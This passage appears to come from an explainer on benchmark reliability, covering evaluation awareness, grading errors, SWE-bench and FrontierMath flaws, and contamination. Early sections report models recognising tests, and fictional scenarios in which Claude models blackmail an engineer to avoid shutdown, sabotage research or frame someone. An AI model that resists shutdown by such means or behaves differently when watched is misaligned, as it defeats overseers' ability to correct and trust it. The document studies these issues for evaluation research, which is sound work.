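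A third method is to search a model's internal activity for a pattern that separates tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found such a pattern in all six models it examined. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) used a similar method and concluded that models may easily identify current deception tests as artificial.

Recognition matters only if it changes behaviour. The best evidence that it does comes from experiments in which researchers strengthened or suppressed these internal patterns. Li and colleagues cite several in which doing so changed safety-related behaviour. The interventions may also disturb other things inside a model, so the experiments don't show how large the effect is in an ordinary test.

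There are also reasons to be cautious about the detection rates. Asking a model whether something is a test brings up a possibility that might never have come up otherwise. Many of the test records were short questions and answers, which are easy to recognise because few users write like that. The result also depends on the wording of the question. When shown records from GDPval, the benchmark of professional tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never gave measuring a model as the likely motive, but when asked where the same records came from, it nearly always answered that they came from a test. These answers are compatible, because a task can look useful to somebody and still look like part of a benchmark.

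Building tests from real conversations can make them harder for a model to recognise. In 2025, Williams, Raymond and Carroll proposed on OpenAI's alignment blog that testers take a real conversation, remove the last reply and have the new model write its own, so that the user's messages are authentic.

The rest of the conversation still contains another model's replies. Li and colleagues found that the choice of that other model affects how test-like a conversation seems. Every model they tried rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like. Having the new model rewrite up to nine of the last messages did not remove the differences. They recommend using conversations from the same family of models as the one under test. That helps with chat, but for an agent the tester also has to recreate the files, websites and other systems it was using, and any of these might reveal that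 it is being tested.

### Learning the test without the value

Even if a model never recognises a test, its developer can train it to pass. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how such training affects behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic had found that Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In the best-known one, an AI system learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair, so it could blackmail him.

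The main measure was the average rate of misbehaviour in three such scenarios, covering blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4's rate was 22%. The team then had Claude generate thousands of new scenarios with a similar structure and trained the model on responses that resisted the temptation. This reduced the rate only to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much training text it fell to about 1%.

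Training on scenarios like the test almost solved the problem by the usual standard, but it did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on scenarios like the test.

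The alternative was a set of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks an AI for advice. For example, the user might be able to reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight. Claude drafted the replies and then rewrote them to fit Anthropic's constitution. The AI never had to resist temptation itself in these conversations. Training on them still reduced misbehaviour on the test as much as training on the largest set of scenarios similar to the test, with about one twenty-eighth of the text. It also produced the best overall result on the audit.

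The quality of the replies was crucial. Without the final rewriting step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely lower than with no training. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

Among models trained on such documents, those that could recall more of the constitution also tended to do better on the blackmail test. This is a rare case of stated values predicting behaviour, but the amount of training could explain both the recall and the test results. Kutasov and colleagues also found that a model's answers depended on whether they asked what "Claude" thinks or what "you" think. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude, which is relevant to any company that gives its assistant its own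 name.

One company ran these experiments, mostly on its own small and medium-sized models. The audits are also tests, so they may miss problems that appear only in real use. Even so, the difference between the two kinds of training is a serious problem for anyone who publishes a values test.

A developer can weaken such a test without copying any of its items, by training a model on thousands of new scenarios with the same structure. A search of the training data for the original items would find nothing. Keeping some items secret won't help much if they have the same form as the public ones, because a model that has learned the form will pass those too.

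A builder should therefore keep a second test of the same value private, and give it a different form. For example, if the public items ask a model whether it would admit a mistake, the private ones could give an agent a task it is likely to fail and check what it reports. The builder should also ask developers whether they trained on similar scenarios. Publishing the principles behind a test is probably less harmful than publishing the scenarios, since training on principles and the reasons for them is what carried over to new situations.

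## How are open-ended answers graded, and how often is the grading wrong?

A benchmark with realistic, well-chosen items can still produce misleading scores if its grader makes mistakes. Multiple-choice questions mostly avoid this problem because a program only has to compare a letter with the answer key. Proofs, legal opinions and software are much harder to grade because many different answers can be correct, and many wrong ones can look correct.

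### Five ways to grade

The simplest grading method is exact match, the answer-key check that GSM8K uses. It can mark a correct answer wrong because of its format. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* gives the example of "$4.00" being marked wrong when the answer key has "4". Benchmark builders can reduce this problem by comparing values instead of text. In FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, the model submits a short Python function that returns the answer, often as a number or an algebraic expression.

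For programming tasks, the grader usually runs the model's code and tests what it does. For essays and advice, professionals can write a rubric, and judge models are increasingly used to decide whether an answer meets each criterion. Judge models can also compare an answer with a key when the two may be worded differently. Having experts read every answer is the most expensive option.

| Grader | Cost | Usual bias | Typical error |
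|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Almost nothing | Against answers in an unexpected form | Rejects "$4.00" when the key is "4" |
| Program tests | Cheap to run, slow to write well | Towards the original programmer's solution | Rejects working code over a name, or passes code with an untested bug |
| Rubric | Hours of professional time per item, plus a grader to apply it | Towards what its writer thought of | Gives no credit for a good point that isn't listed |
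| Judge model | Low per answer | Too lenient or too strict, depending on the judge and the task | Fails to see that two answers are equivalent |
| Expert review | Sometimes over an hour per answer | Towards the expert's own taste | Another expert would have decided differently |

### Do judge models agree with people?

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collected 13 studies that compared judge models with medical experts, and found agreement rates from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. But these rates depend on how many experts the judge has to agree with. In one of the studies, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51%.

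Some of this agreement is also due to chance. In *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended legal tasks, a judge model and three legal experts agreed on 79.4% of individual rubric items, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.589. The experts and the judge still ranked the models in much the same order, since scattered errors tend to average out over many items.

Grading errors bias a score when most of them go in the same direction. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tests answers to questions about statutes, the judge and human raters agreed on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. Another 10.8% were accepted by people but rejected by the judge, and only 0.9% were rejected by people but accepted by the judge. As a result, the judge gave the model 62.1%, while people would have given it 72.0%. The judge tended to reject answers that were accurate but lacked detail.

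Other judges are too generous. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) reports that judge models marked 55.6% to 62.9% of the criteria in one dataset as met, while human graders marked 47.1% as met. A benchmark builder therefore has to measure the bias of each judge on each task and can't apply a standard correction. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends comparing the judge with expert labels and reporting how often it wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects on each line of the checklist.

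Judge models need to be checked against experts even when they agree with one another. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested a method that clarifies rubrics without using human labels. Afterwards, the judges agreed more often with one another but no more often with people, so a team that measured only agreement between judges would have concluded that its grading had improved.

Human experts are also an imperfect standard, as the physicians' disagreements over HealthBench showed. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark built on German law, several reviewers graded the same answers, and their highest and lowest marks differed by an average of 23.9 points, the equivalent of several grades. The judge model's average mark was almost identical to the reviewers'. But one judge failed a statistical test of whether it could replace a human expert when the answers were written by models, which are the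 answers a benchmark needs it to grade. It passed when the answers were written by people. This result is tentative because there were few reviewers.

### When the choice of judge changes the ranking

Mathematics should be an easier case, because mathematicians can usually settle whether an answer is correct. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, studied Omni-MATH, a collection of 4,428 competition problems. To produce a revised collection, Omni-MATH-2, a mathematician read every problem twice. The team edited 647 problems and set aside 247 that a judge could not grade against an answer key, such as those that asked for a proof or referred to a missing picture.

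Five models then answered the remaining 4,181 problems, and two judges graded the answers. The judges were Omni-Judge, a small model that the builders of Omni-MATH had trained for the purpose, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.

| Model | Score with Omni-Judge | Score with GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% |
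| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% |

Gemini 3 Pro ranked third when Omni-Judge graded the answers and first when GPT-5 mini did. On the hardest quarter of the problems, its scores from the two judges differed by 12 points.

To find out which judge was right, two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the judges disagreed. In 14 cases the problem or the answer key was faulty. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the remaining cases, usually because it failed to recognise equivalent answers. For example, in a problem about the height of a cone, it rejected the model's answer of (3 + √93)/6 even though this equals the key's answer of 1/2 + √93/6.

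The 96.4% applies only to answers on which the judges disagreed. These made up about 8% of GPT-5's answers, so Omni-Judge probably misgraded around 7% of all GPT-5's answers. The judges' totals for GPT-5 differed by only one point because the errors went both ways. The totals imply that Omni-Judge rejected about 190 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted, and accepted about 150 that GPT-5 mini rejected. Gemini 3 Pro's rank changed because the errors in its grading did not cancel. Comparing only the total scores for GPT-5 would not have revealed the problem.

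The better judge, GPT-5 mini, still depended on the answer key. One problem is to find all pairs of positive integers (m, n) for which mn − 1 divides m² + n², and the key lists four pairs. GPT-5 correctly described an infinite family of pairs. The pair (9, 2) isn't in the key, but it is a solution because 9 × 2 − 1 = 17 divides 81 + 4 = 85. GPT-5 mini marked GPT-5's answer wrong because its instructions required answers to match the key.

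Both judges also marked sensible replies wrong. On 28 of the 61 problems with images, which had been set aside, GPT-5 replied that there was not enough information. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong.

### How SWE-bench turns old bug fixes into a test

Grading with program tests avoids the inconsistency of a judge model. The best-known benchmark that uses such tests is SWE-bench, which takes its tasks from the development history of open-source projects.

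Open-source programmers usually keep their code on a public site such as GitHub. When users find a bug, they describe it in a post called an issue. A programmer with a fix then submits a proposed change to the code, called a pull request, often with tests showing that the fix works. The project's maintainers review it and either merge it into the code or ask for changes.

SWE-bench, released in 2023, collected such issues from 12 projects written in Python. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix. It has to write a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The grader runs tests that the model hasn't seen. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, and others check that everything else still works. The model gets the point only if every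 test passes.

The tasks come from real programming work, and the grading is repeatable and takes few resources. But the programmers wrote the tests to check their own fixes and had no reason to allow for somebody else's. Some tests rejected correct patches, some issues were too vague to act on, and some tests failed because of how the computer was set up.

In 2024 OpenAI hired software engineers to check 1,699 of the tasks for these problems, with three engineers reading each one. The 500 tasks that passed became SWE-bench Verified, which most leading AI companies then used in their announcements.

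### What OpenAI found in February 2026

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

They found serious problems in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too narrow because they required details of one particular solution. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide because they checked for things that weren't in the task description. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

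One example of narrow tests comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code for mistakes. A user complained that pyreverse, its tool for drawing diagrams of programs, ignored type hints, which state what kind of data a variable holds. The programmer who fixed this wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`. The complaint never mentions that name, but the tests import the function by name. A model could fix the bug correctly and still fail because it gave its function a different name.

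A task from the mathematics library sympy shows the opposite fault. The original pull request fixed three separate issues, and the tests cover all three, but the task description includes only one. Models often fixed that one correctly and failed the tests for the other two.

In 2024, three engineers checked each task and missed these faults. A reader who sees a vague issue next to a sensible-looking fix may not notice how many other fixes would have been equally sensible. By 2026, the auditors could also look at hundreds of failed attempts from strong models, which probably helped them find the faults.

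### Why a vague task with a strict test rewards memory

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One came from the web framework Django, and its tests required a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description didn't clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter with that name around version 4.1.

OpenAI then tested how much GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had memorized about the tasks. GPT-5 received each task's description, fix and tests, and had 15 turns to get these details from each model. A judge model rated how much each reply revealed, and in the strongest cases another judge checked that GPT-5 had not supplied the answer itself. All three models could reproduce the reference fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for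 word. Gemini 3 Flash gave the fix for one Django task from little more than its identification number.

OpenAI doesn't report what share of the tasks each model remembered, so the probe shows contamination in all three models without showing how much it raised their scores. But a rough calculation shows why flawed tasks make memory so valuable. Suppose the tests require an unstated name. A model passes if it fixes the bug and also produces the name, either from memory or by guessing:

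chance of passing = s × (m + (1 − m) × g)

Here s is the chance that the model can fix the bug, m is the chance that it recalls the name, and g is the chance that it guesses the name otherwise. Suppose two equally skilled models have s = 0.9 and g = 0.05. The model with no memory of the task (m = 0) passes 4.5% of the time. If the other recalls the name half the time (m = 0.5), it passes 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05), or about 47% of the time. A sound task doesn't require a particular name, so g is 1 and both models pass 90% of the time.

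If all 82 flawed tasks worked like this, the second model would solve about 35 more of them. That would add seven points to its score on the full benchmark, more than the best models had gained in the previous six months.

### What does a score above 90% mean?

A model that solved every sound task and none of the 82 flawed ones would score

(500 − 82) / 500 = 83.6%

Models have since scored above 90% on SWE-bench Verified. A score of 90% requires solving 450 of the 500 tasks, so at least 32 of those solved must be among the 82 that OpenAI found to be flawed. Models may have passed some of these by remembering the fix, and others by knowing how the project later developed. A model could also be good at guessing what the original programmer would have done. That skill is somewhat useful, but it isn't what people think the benchmark measures.

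The ceiling of 83.6% is approximate. OpenAI described the flawed tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", and a model can solve a merely difficult task honestly. The 362 tasks that the audit did not cover may also have flaws. Because o3 solved them consistently, their tests can't be impossible to pass, but they could be too easy. OpenAI chose the 138 audited tasks for their difficulty, so the 59.4% flaw rate is not an estimate for the whole benchmark, where 82 of 500 tasks (16.4%) are known to be flawed.

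OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI competes with the companies whose scores appear on the same leaderboards, so it has an interest in which benchmarks people use. But outsiders can easily check its two detailed examples.

### Tests that wrong code can pass

Incorrect code can also pass program tests. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so a patch can break another part of the program and still pass. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) took passing patches from three coding tools and ran all the developers' tests on them. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed.

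Even the developers' full tests can miss bugs, so other teams wrote more tests. *UTBoost* (2025) found 169 incorrect patches that SWE-bench Verified had accepted, and correcting the grades changed 11 of 45 places on the leaderboard. *SWE-ABS* (2026) rejected 2,184 of 11,041 accepted patches (19.8%), and the top agent, which had scored 78.8%, fell to fifth place. The team also had to fix its new tests for 53 tasks because they were fitted too closely to particular solutions.

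Some errors therefore lower a model's score on SWE-bench Verified, while others raise it. These errors may partly cancel in the total, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel equally for every model.

### The recommended replacement had the same faults

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks drawn from both public and private code. OpenAI's probe had found less evidence of memorised answers there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. The best score on the 731 public tasks then attracted attention because it had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

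OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, which it describes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks by examining the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. Investigator agents then ran tests and read the surrounding code for these tasks, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each task and found 249 broken (34.1%). From these results, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

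The audit found the two faults already known from SWE-bench Verified: tests that are too strict and descriptions that omit what the tests require. It also found misleading descriptions, and tests that cover so little of the requested feature that incomplete work can pass.

Tasks with weak test coverage are too easy, so they don't lower the ceiling on scores. The engineers chose weak coverage as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark. The other flawed tasks, about 24.7% of the benchmark, were unfairly hard, which gives a ceiling of roughly 75% for a model that solves only the fair ones. The agents' figures give about 77%. The best score, 80.3%, is above both, so even on this benchmark some models were passing tests that a correct solution could easily fail.

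OpenAI thinks the trouble starts with the source material, because the issue, tests and merged code were never meant to form a self-contained exam. Maintainers and contributors often settle what a change should do in long discussions. OpenAI now wants benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models.

### Errors in 42% of FrontierMath

Writing items from scratch doesn't guarantee correct answers either. Expert mathematicians wrote the FrontierMath problems and others reviewed them, but after having a random sample reviewed a second time, Epoch AI estimated that about 1 in 20 problems had errors. It later reported in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* that it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems, and it assumed an error rate of 10% to be on the safe side.

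In May 2026 Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then went through the set. The corrected version of 12 June fixed 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, leaving 338, according to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. These changes affected 147 problems, or 42% of the original set.

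Scores rose after the correction, but the models' rankings stayed broadly the same, according to the news site backlist, which relayed Epoch AI's announcement. One would expect this, because every model that solves a problem with a wrong answer key loses a point. Omni-Judge's mistakes distorted the ranking more because they depended on how each model wrote its answers.

The correction still matters to anyone who uses the scores for more than ranking models. In the old version, a model could not have scored much above the share of problems with correct answer keys by solving the problems correctly. Anyone tracking when AI could solve most of these problems would have seen progress level off because of errors in the keys.

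### How common are faulty items?

Estimates of the error rate across all kinds of benchmarks vary a lot. Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (December 2025) reported a research team's estimate that 5% have potentially serious flaws. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and the model reported major problems in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate was lowest in mathematics (13.2%) and coding (14.1%) and highest in safety and alignment (42.2%), where just over half of the problems concerned the grading.

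The automated auditor also makes mistakes. On three benchmarks with lists of confirmed faults, between 41% and 58% of the findings from an earlier version clearly matched a listed fault. Some of the rest were probably real faults missing from the lists, since the auditor also found errors that maintainers had overlooked. But the true rate of major problems could easily be well below 25.7%.

Removing the tasks with reported problems raised the average score on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9% and changed the ranking of the models. Some increase would be expected, because models fail faulty tasks more often and removing hard tasks of any kind raises the average. The audit is most useful as a list of items for a person to check.

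### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Even a perfect set of tests checks only what the code does. Maintainers also care whether others can read it, whether it fits the rest of the project, and whether it changes anything nobody asked to change.

For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five models from 2024 and 2025, without being told whether a person or a model had written each one. METR asked them to accept each patch or request changes, as they would in their normal work.

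The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treated 68% as the highest score anyone could expect and rescaled the models' results to match, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still about 24 points lower than the automated ones, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was about 35 points. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

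Some rejected patches had poor style, while others broke something else or did not fix the bug. GPT-5's code quality was considerably worse than the Anthropic models'.

METR cautions that the models had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would read the comments and try again, and that better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. The maintainers also lacked the automatic checks they normally rely on. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now well behind the best models.

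METR also looked for patches that the tests had wrongly rejected and found them for only 1 of 27 issues, which seems inconsistent with OpenAI's 82 flawed tasks. But the sample was small and did not include pylint or sympy. The maintainers also rejected a third of the merged human patches, so they would have rejected some of the correct patches that failed the tests.

FrontierCode grades every code change by whether a project's maintainer would merge it. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, released the benchmark in June 2026. More than 20 open-source developers built 150 tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Every task has a list of weighted criteria, some of which are "blockers", requirements a change must meet before a maintainer would merge it. A change that fails any blocker scores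 zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

Ordinary tests check what the code does, and a judge model reviews qualities such as readability. If the model being evaluated has written its own tests, the grader runs them on the unfixed code. They should fail there, because a test that passes before the bug is fixed hasn't detected it. For tasks with many valid solutions, a language model adapts the tests to the names in the patch. This would have solved the `get_annotation` problem, but it lets a language model alter the test.

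Before a task goes into the benchmark, its author has to write a lazy or wrong solution and see if it passes, then write a valid solution unlike the reference and see if it fails. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer false positives than SWE-bench Pro, although elsewhere in their announcement they apply the 81% to all grading errors.

One of their examples shows how strict a blocker can be. The task was to add a function, `LOG_WARNING`, and use it for every warning in the program. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and sent the rest directly to the same place. The output is identical, but if somebody later changes where `LOG_WARNING` sends its messages, the warning will be split between two places. A careful maintainer would object, though perhaps not every maintainer would refuse to merge the patch over it. METR's reviewers rejected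 a third of the human patches that their own projects had accepted, so a blocker may partly reflect one person's taste.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, released in October 2026, draws on 55% more repositories than the previous version and has 43% more blockers. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch, 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. Weaker models fell much further. Kimi K3 went from 44.2% to 17.7%, so its distance from the leader grew from about 10 points to 28.

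The change that a real project merged isn't a safe answer key either. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the merged change. The review process often found rare cases that the original code handled badly, and in one project an auditing agent discovered a security flaw, which Cognition reported to the maintainers.

The new version puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that a good programmer would infer without being told. For example, if the description mentions a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a closely related part, the model should fix both. This is closer to real work, where people who ask for a bug to be fixed seldom list every place it occurs.

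It also resembles what OpenAI counted as a fault in SWE-bench Verified, where the tests for a sympy task checked for fixes that the description had left out. Supposedly, a programmer could work out FrontierCode's unstated requirements from the request and the surrounding code, but could not have guessed that the sympy task covered two other issues. What a programmer could be expected to work out is a matter of judgement. A benchmark builder could test it by giving the description and the code to several programmers who haven't seen the criteria, and dropping any requirement that most of them miss.

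## How do test answers get into training data, and how much do they raise scores?

Even perfect grading can't distinguish a model that solved a problem from one that memorized the answer, as some models did with SWE-bench fixes. In controlled experiments, contamination has raised scores by anywhere from zero to more than 40 percentage points. The effect depends mainly on how often the answers appeared in training, how late they appeared, and how many items the model could already solve.

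### Routes into the training data

The simplest way for test answers to get into training data is through copies on the web. In *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024) searched GitHub for the 164 problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark. Every problem appeared at least 43 times, and the median was 99.

Copies of test items also spread through the datasets that developers share. The Olmo 3 team filtered test items out of its training data, but *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) found that the reinforcement learning data still contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of 1,000 logic puzzles. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

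Research papers often print sample items with their solutions. The GSM8K paper did this with a problem about Tina's sodas, though the answer it printed was wrong. People also post solutions to competition problems on forums. For a SWE-bench task, the answer is in later versions of the project the task came from.

Users can also leak a test by running it on a commercial model, because the company receives the test items and may later select those conversations for training. Matton and colleagues gave one commercial system parts of HumanEval problems that didn't include enough information to tell what the function should do. The system replied with HumanEval's exact solution, though it could just as easily have learned that from GitHub.

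Developers usually filter training data by looking for long runs of words or characters that also occur in the test. Paraphrases and translations of test questions get past such filters. *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which further training on translations of English benchmarks improved a model's scores on the English originals.

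Synthetic data, meaning training examples written by a model, can contain close variants of test items without anyone copying them. Matton and colleagues found many near-equivalents of HumanEval problems in a popular synthetic dataset of coding tasks. Adding that dataset to one model's training raised its HumanEval score by 9% but did not raise its score on 161 new problems the team had commissioned. The dataset's creators may have used HumanEval problems as examples, or the number of possible short programming puzzles may be limited.

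Some developers presumably train on the test deliberately. This distorts the score just as accidental training does, and outsiders can seldom tell which happened.

In the last route, developers save many versions of a model during training and may release the one with the best benchmark score, which can raise scores even if no test items are in the training data. *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists such repeated use of the same test as a separate form of leakage. Suppose ten versions are equally good, and each would score 80% on an unlimited supply of HumanEval-style problems. If their scores on the actual 164 items correlate at 0.5, the best of the ten will score about 83.4% on average, just by luck. *Tulu 3* (2024) checked for this by keeping a second set of benchmarks out of development. On average, its choices of training data also worked well on those benchmarks.

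### What copies of the MATH test did

Schaeffer and colleagues measured the effect of exact copies by deliberately adding the test set of the MATH benchmark to training data. The test set has 5,000 competition problems, each with a worked solution. They trained small models from scratch in five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, on web text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the whole test set. One copy made up about 0.02% of the text the largest model read.

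With ten copies or fewer, the models solved almost no problems, like the uncontaminated ones. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to nearly the maximum. But on problems that had been reworded or given different numbers, the scores fell back to almost zero, even for models that had seen 316 copies. The models had memorised solutions without learning any mathematics they could use on other problems.

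A single copy had a clear effect on a more sensitive measure, the loss. This is the average of −ln(p) over the tokens of the reference solutions, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. It normally falls as developers spend more computing power on training, roughly following

loss = E + A × C^(−α)

Here C is the amount of computing, A and α are constants fitted to the results, and E is the floor that the loss approaches as C grows without limit. For the uncontaminated models, the estimated floor was 3.594, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 2.7% for each correct token. Almost all the models that had seen one copy had a loss below that floor. With 316 copies, the estimated floor dropped to 0.035, or about 97% per token.

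The results suggest that one copy of the test improved the models' predictions more than any increase in size the team tried, but not enough for them to reproduce whole solutions. Taken literally, the floor implies that one copy helped more than an infinite amount of computing would. But the floor is an extrapolation from five small models and one kind of web text, and text with more mathematics would probably have a lower floor.

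Long solutions are harder to reproduce from memory than short ones because errors accumulate. A model that chooses each memorised token with 99% probability has a 37% chance of reproducing 100 tokens without error, but only a 2% chance of reproducing 400. In the experiment, when the harness made the largest model pick tokens partly at random instead of always choosing the most likely one, accuracy after 316 copies fell by about 45% on short solutions and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens. The effect of contamination on the score can therefore depend on the harness settings.

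Further training could weaken the effect. More training on fresh text lowered the loss of uncontaminated models but raised it for heavily contaminated ones, because the copies became a smaller share of their training data. Fine-tuning on MATH's official training problems helped models trained on fewer than ten copies of the test and hurt those trained on more. The contaminated models learned to handle new problems but also forgot the memorised solutions, which had lowered their loss more. A developer who sees a score drop after fine-tuning might wrongly conclude that the model has become worse at mathematics.

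These models are thousands of times smaller than leading ones and could barely do mathematics. A model that can already solve most of MATH has much less to gain from memorizing the answers.

### How much models forget

Multiple-choice tests are easier to contaminate, because a model only has to rank one short option above a few others. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) put questions from seven such benchmarks into training data 4 to 144 times and kept another 10,000 questions out. A model with 774 million parameters correctly answered 49.2% of the questions kept out, 64.8% of those included four times, and 96.1% of those included 144 times.

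Bordt and colleagues had trained this model on about 20 tokens per parameter, which an influential 2022 study found to be the most efficient use of computing. Developers now often train on far more text than that, and the extra text can erase the advantage a model gets from having seen test questions. In another experiment, they inserted the questions early in the training of a 124-million-parameter model and then continued with fresh text. After further training on five times the efficient amount of text, the model did no better on questions it had seen 144 times than on new ones.

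The same thing happened in a larger model. The team took a partly trained version of OLMo-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, and trained it on four benchmarks, four times each. Its scores rose by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training steps, 87% of that gain had disappeared.

Part of the explanation is weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks a model's internal numbers slightly at every step. The direct contribution of one training step is multiplied by

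(1 − γλ)^T

over the next T steps, where γ is the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) and λ is the strength of the decay. With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, only 5% is left after 100,000 steps. Models in the experiments forgot even faster than this. Bordt and colleagues applied the formula to larger training runs and estimated that Llama 3 405B, a large model from 2024, had probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data. They couldn't test that directly.

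*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the small-model experiment and also found a lot of forgetting, but at the end the model still had a statistically significant advantage on questions it had seen 144 times.

Forgetting removes the effect of contamination only if the answers appear early in training and plenty of new text follows. When Bordt and colleagues instead kept repeating the same 100 million tokens, some of the score advantage remained. Questions spread evenly through training raised scores the most, and a benchmark with 99 copies on GitHub probably reaches a model this way. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning come last, so the model has little time to forget anything it is trained on there, including the ZebraLogic puzzles.

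### From memorised items to an inflated score

Suppose a model could solve a fraction a of a benchmark's items without help. It has seen a share c of the items in training, and memory rescues a fraction r of the seen items that it would otherwise get wrong. Its score will be

score = a + c × r × (1 − a)

Suppose a model can solve 60% of a 500-item benchmark without memorised answers, and it has perfectly memorised the answers to 100 of the items (c = 0.2, r = 1). It would have solved about 60 of those 100 anyway, so memorisation adds about 40 correct answers and raises the score from 60% to about 68%. For a model that can solve 95% without memorised answers, the same 100 items add only about 5 correct answers, or one percentage point.

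Models often memorize test answers imperfectly. In the experiment by Bordt and colleagues, four copies raised the 774-million-parameter model's score by 15.6 points out of a possible 50.8, so r was about 0.31. At that value, the 60% model would gain about 2.5 points instead of 8. With 144 copies, r was 0.92, which would give a gain of 7.4 points.

The formula assumes that memorised items are as hard as the rest, but they may be easier. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier problems in one benchmark were more likely to have equivalents in the training data. A strong model would have solved many of those anyway.

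It also assumes that memorising some test items doesn't help a model answer the others, but some training data improves performance on both. Since GPT-3 in 2020, developers have published comparisons that leave out the contaminated items, but this may not fully correct a contaminated score.

### The same problem in different words

A semantic duplicate is a training text with the same content as a test item in different words. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training text as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item. For example, one task in MBPP, a benchmark of simple Python tasks, is to write a function that turns a list containing other lists into one flat list. The training data contained a function that does this with different names and a different method.

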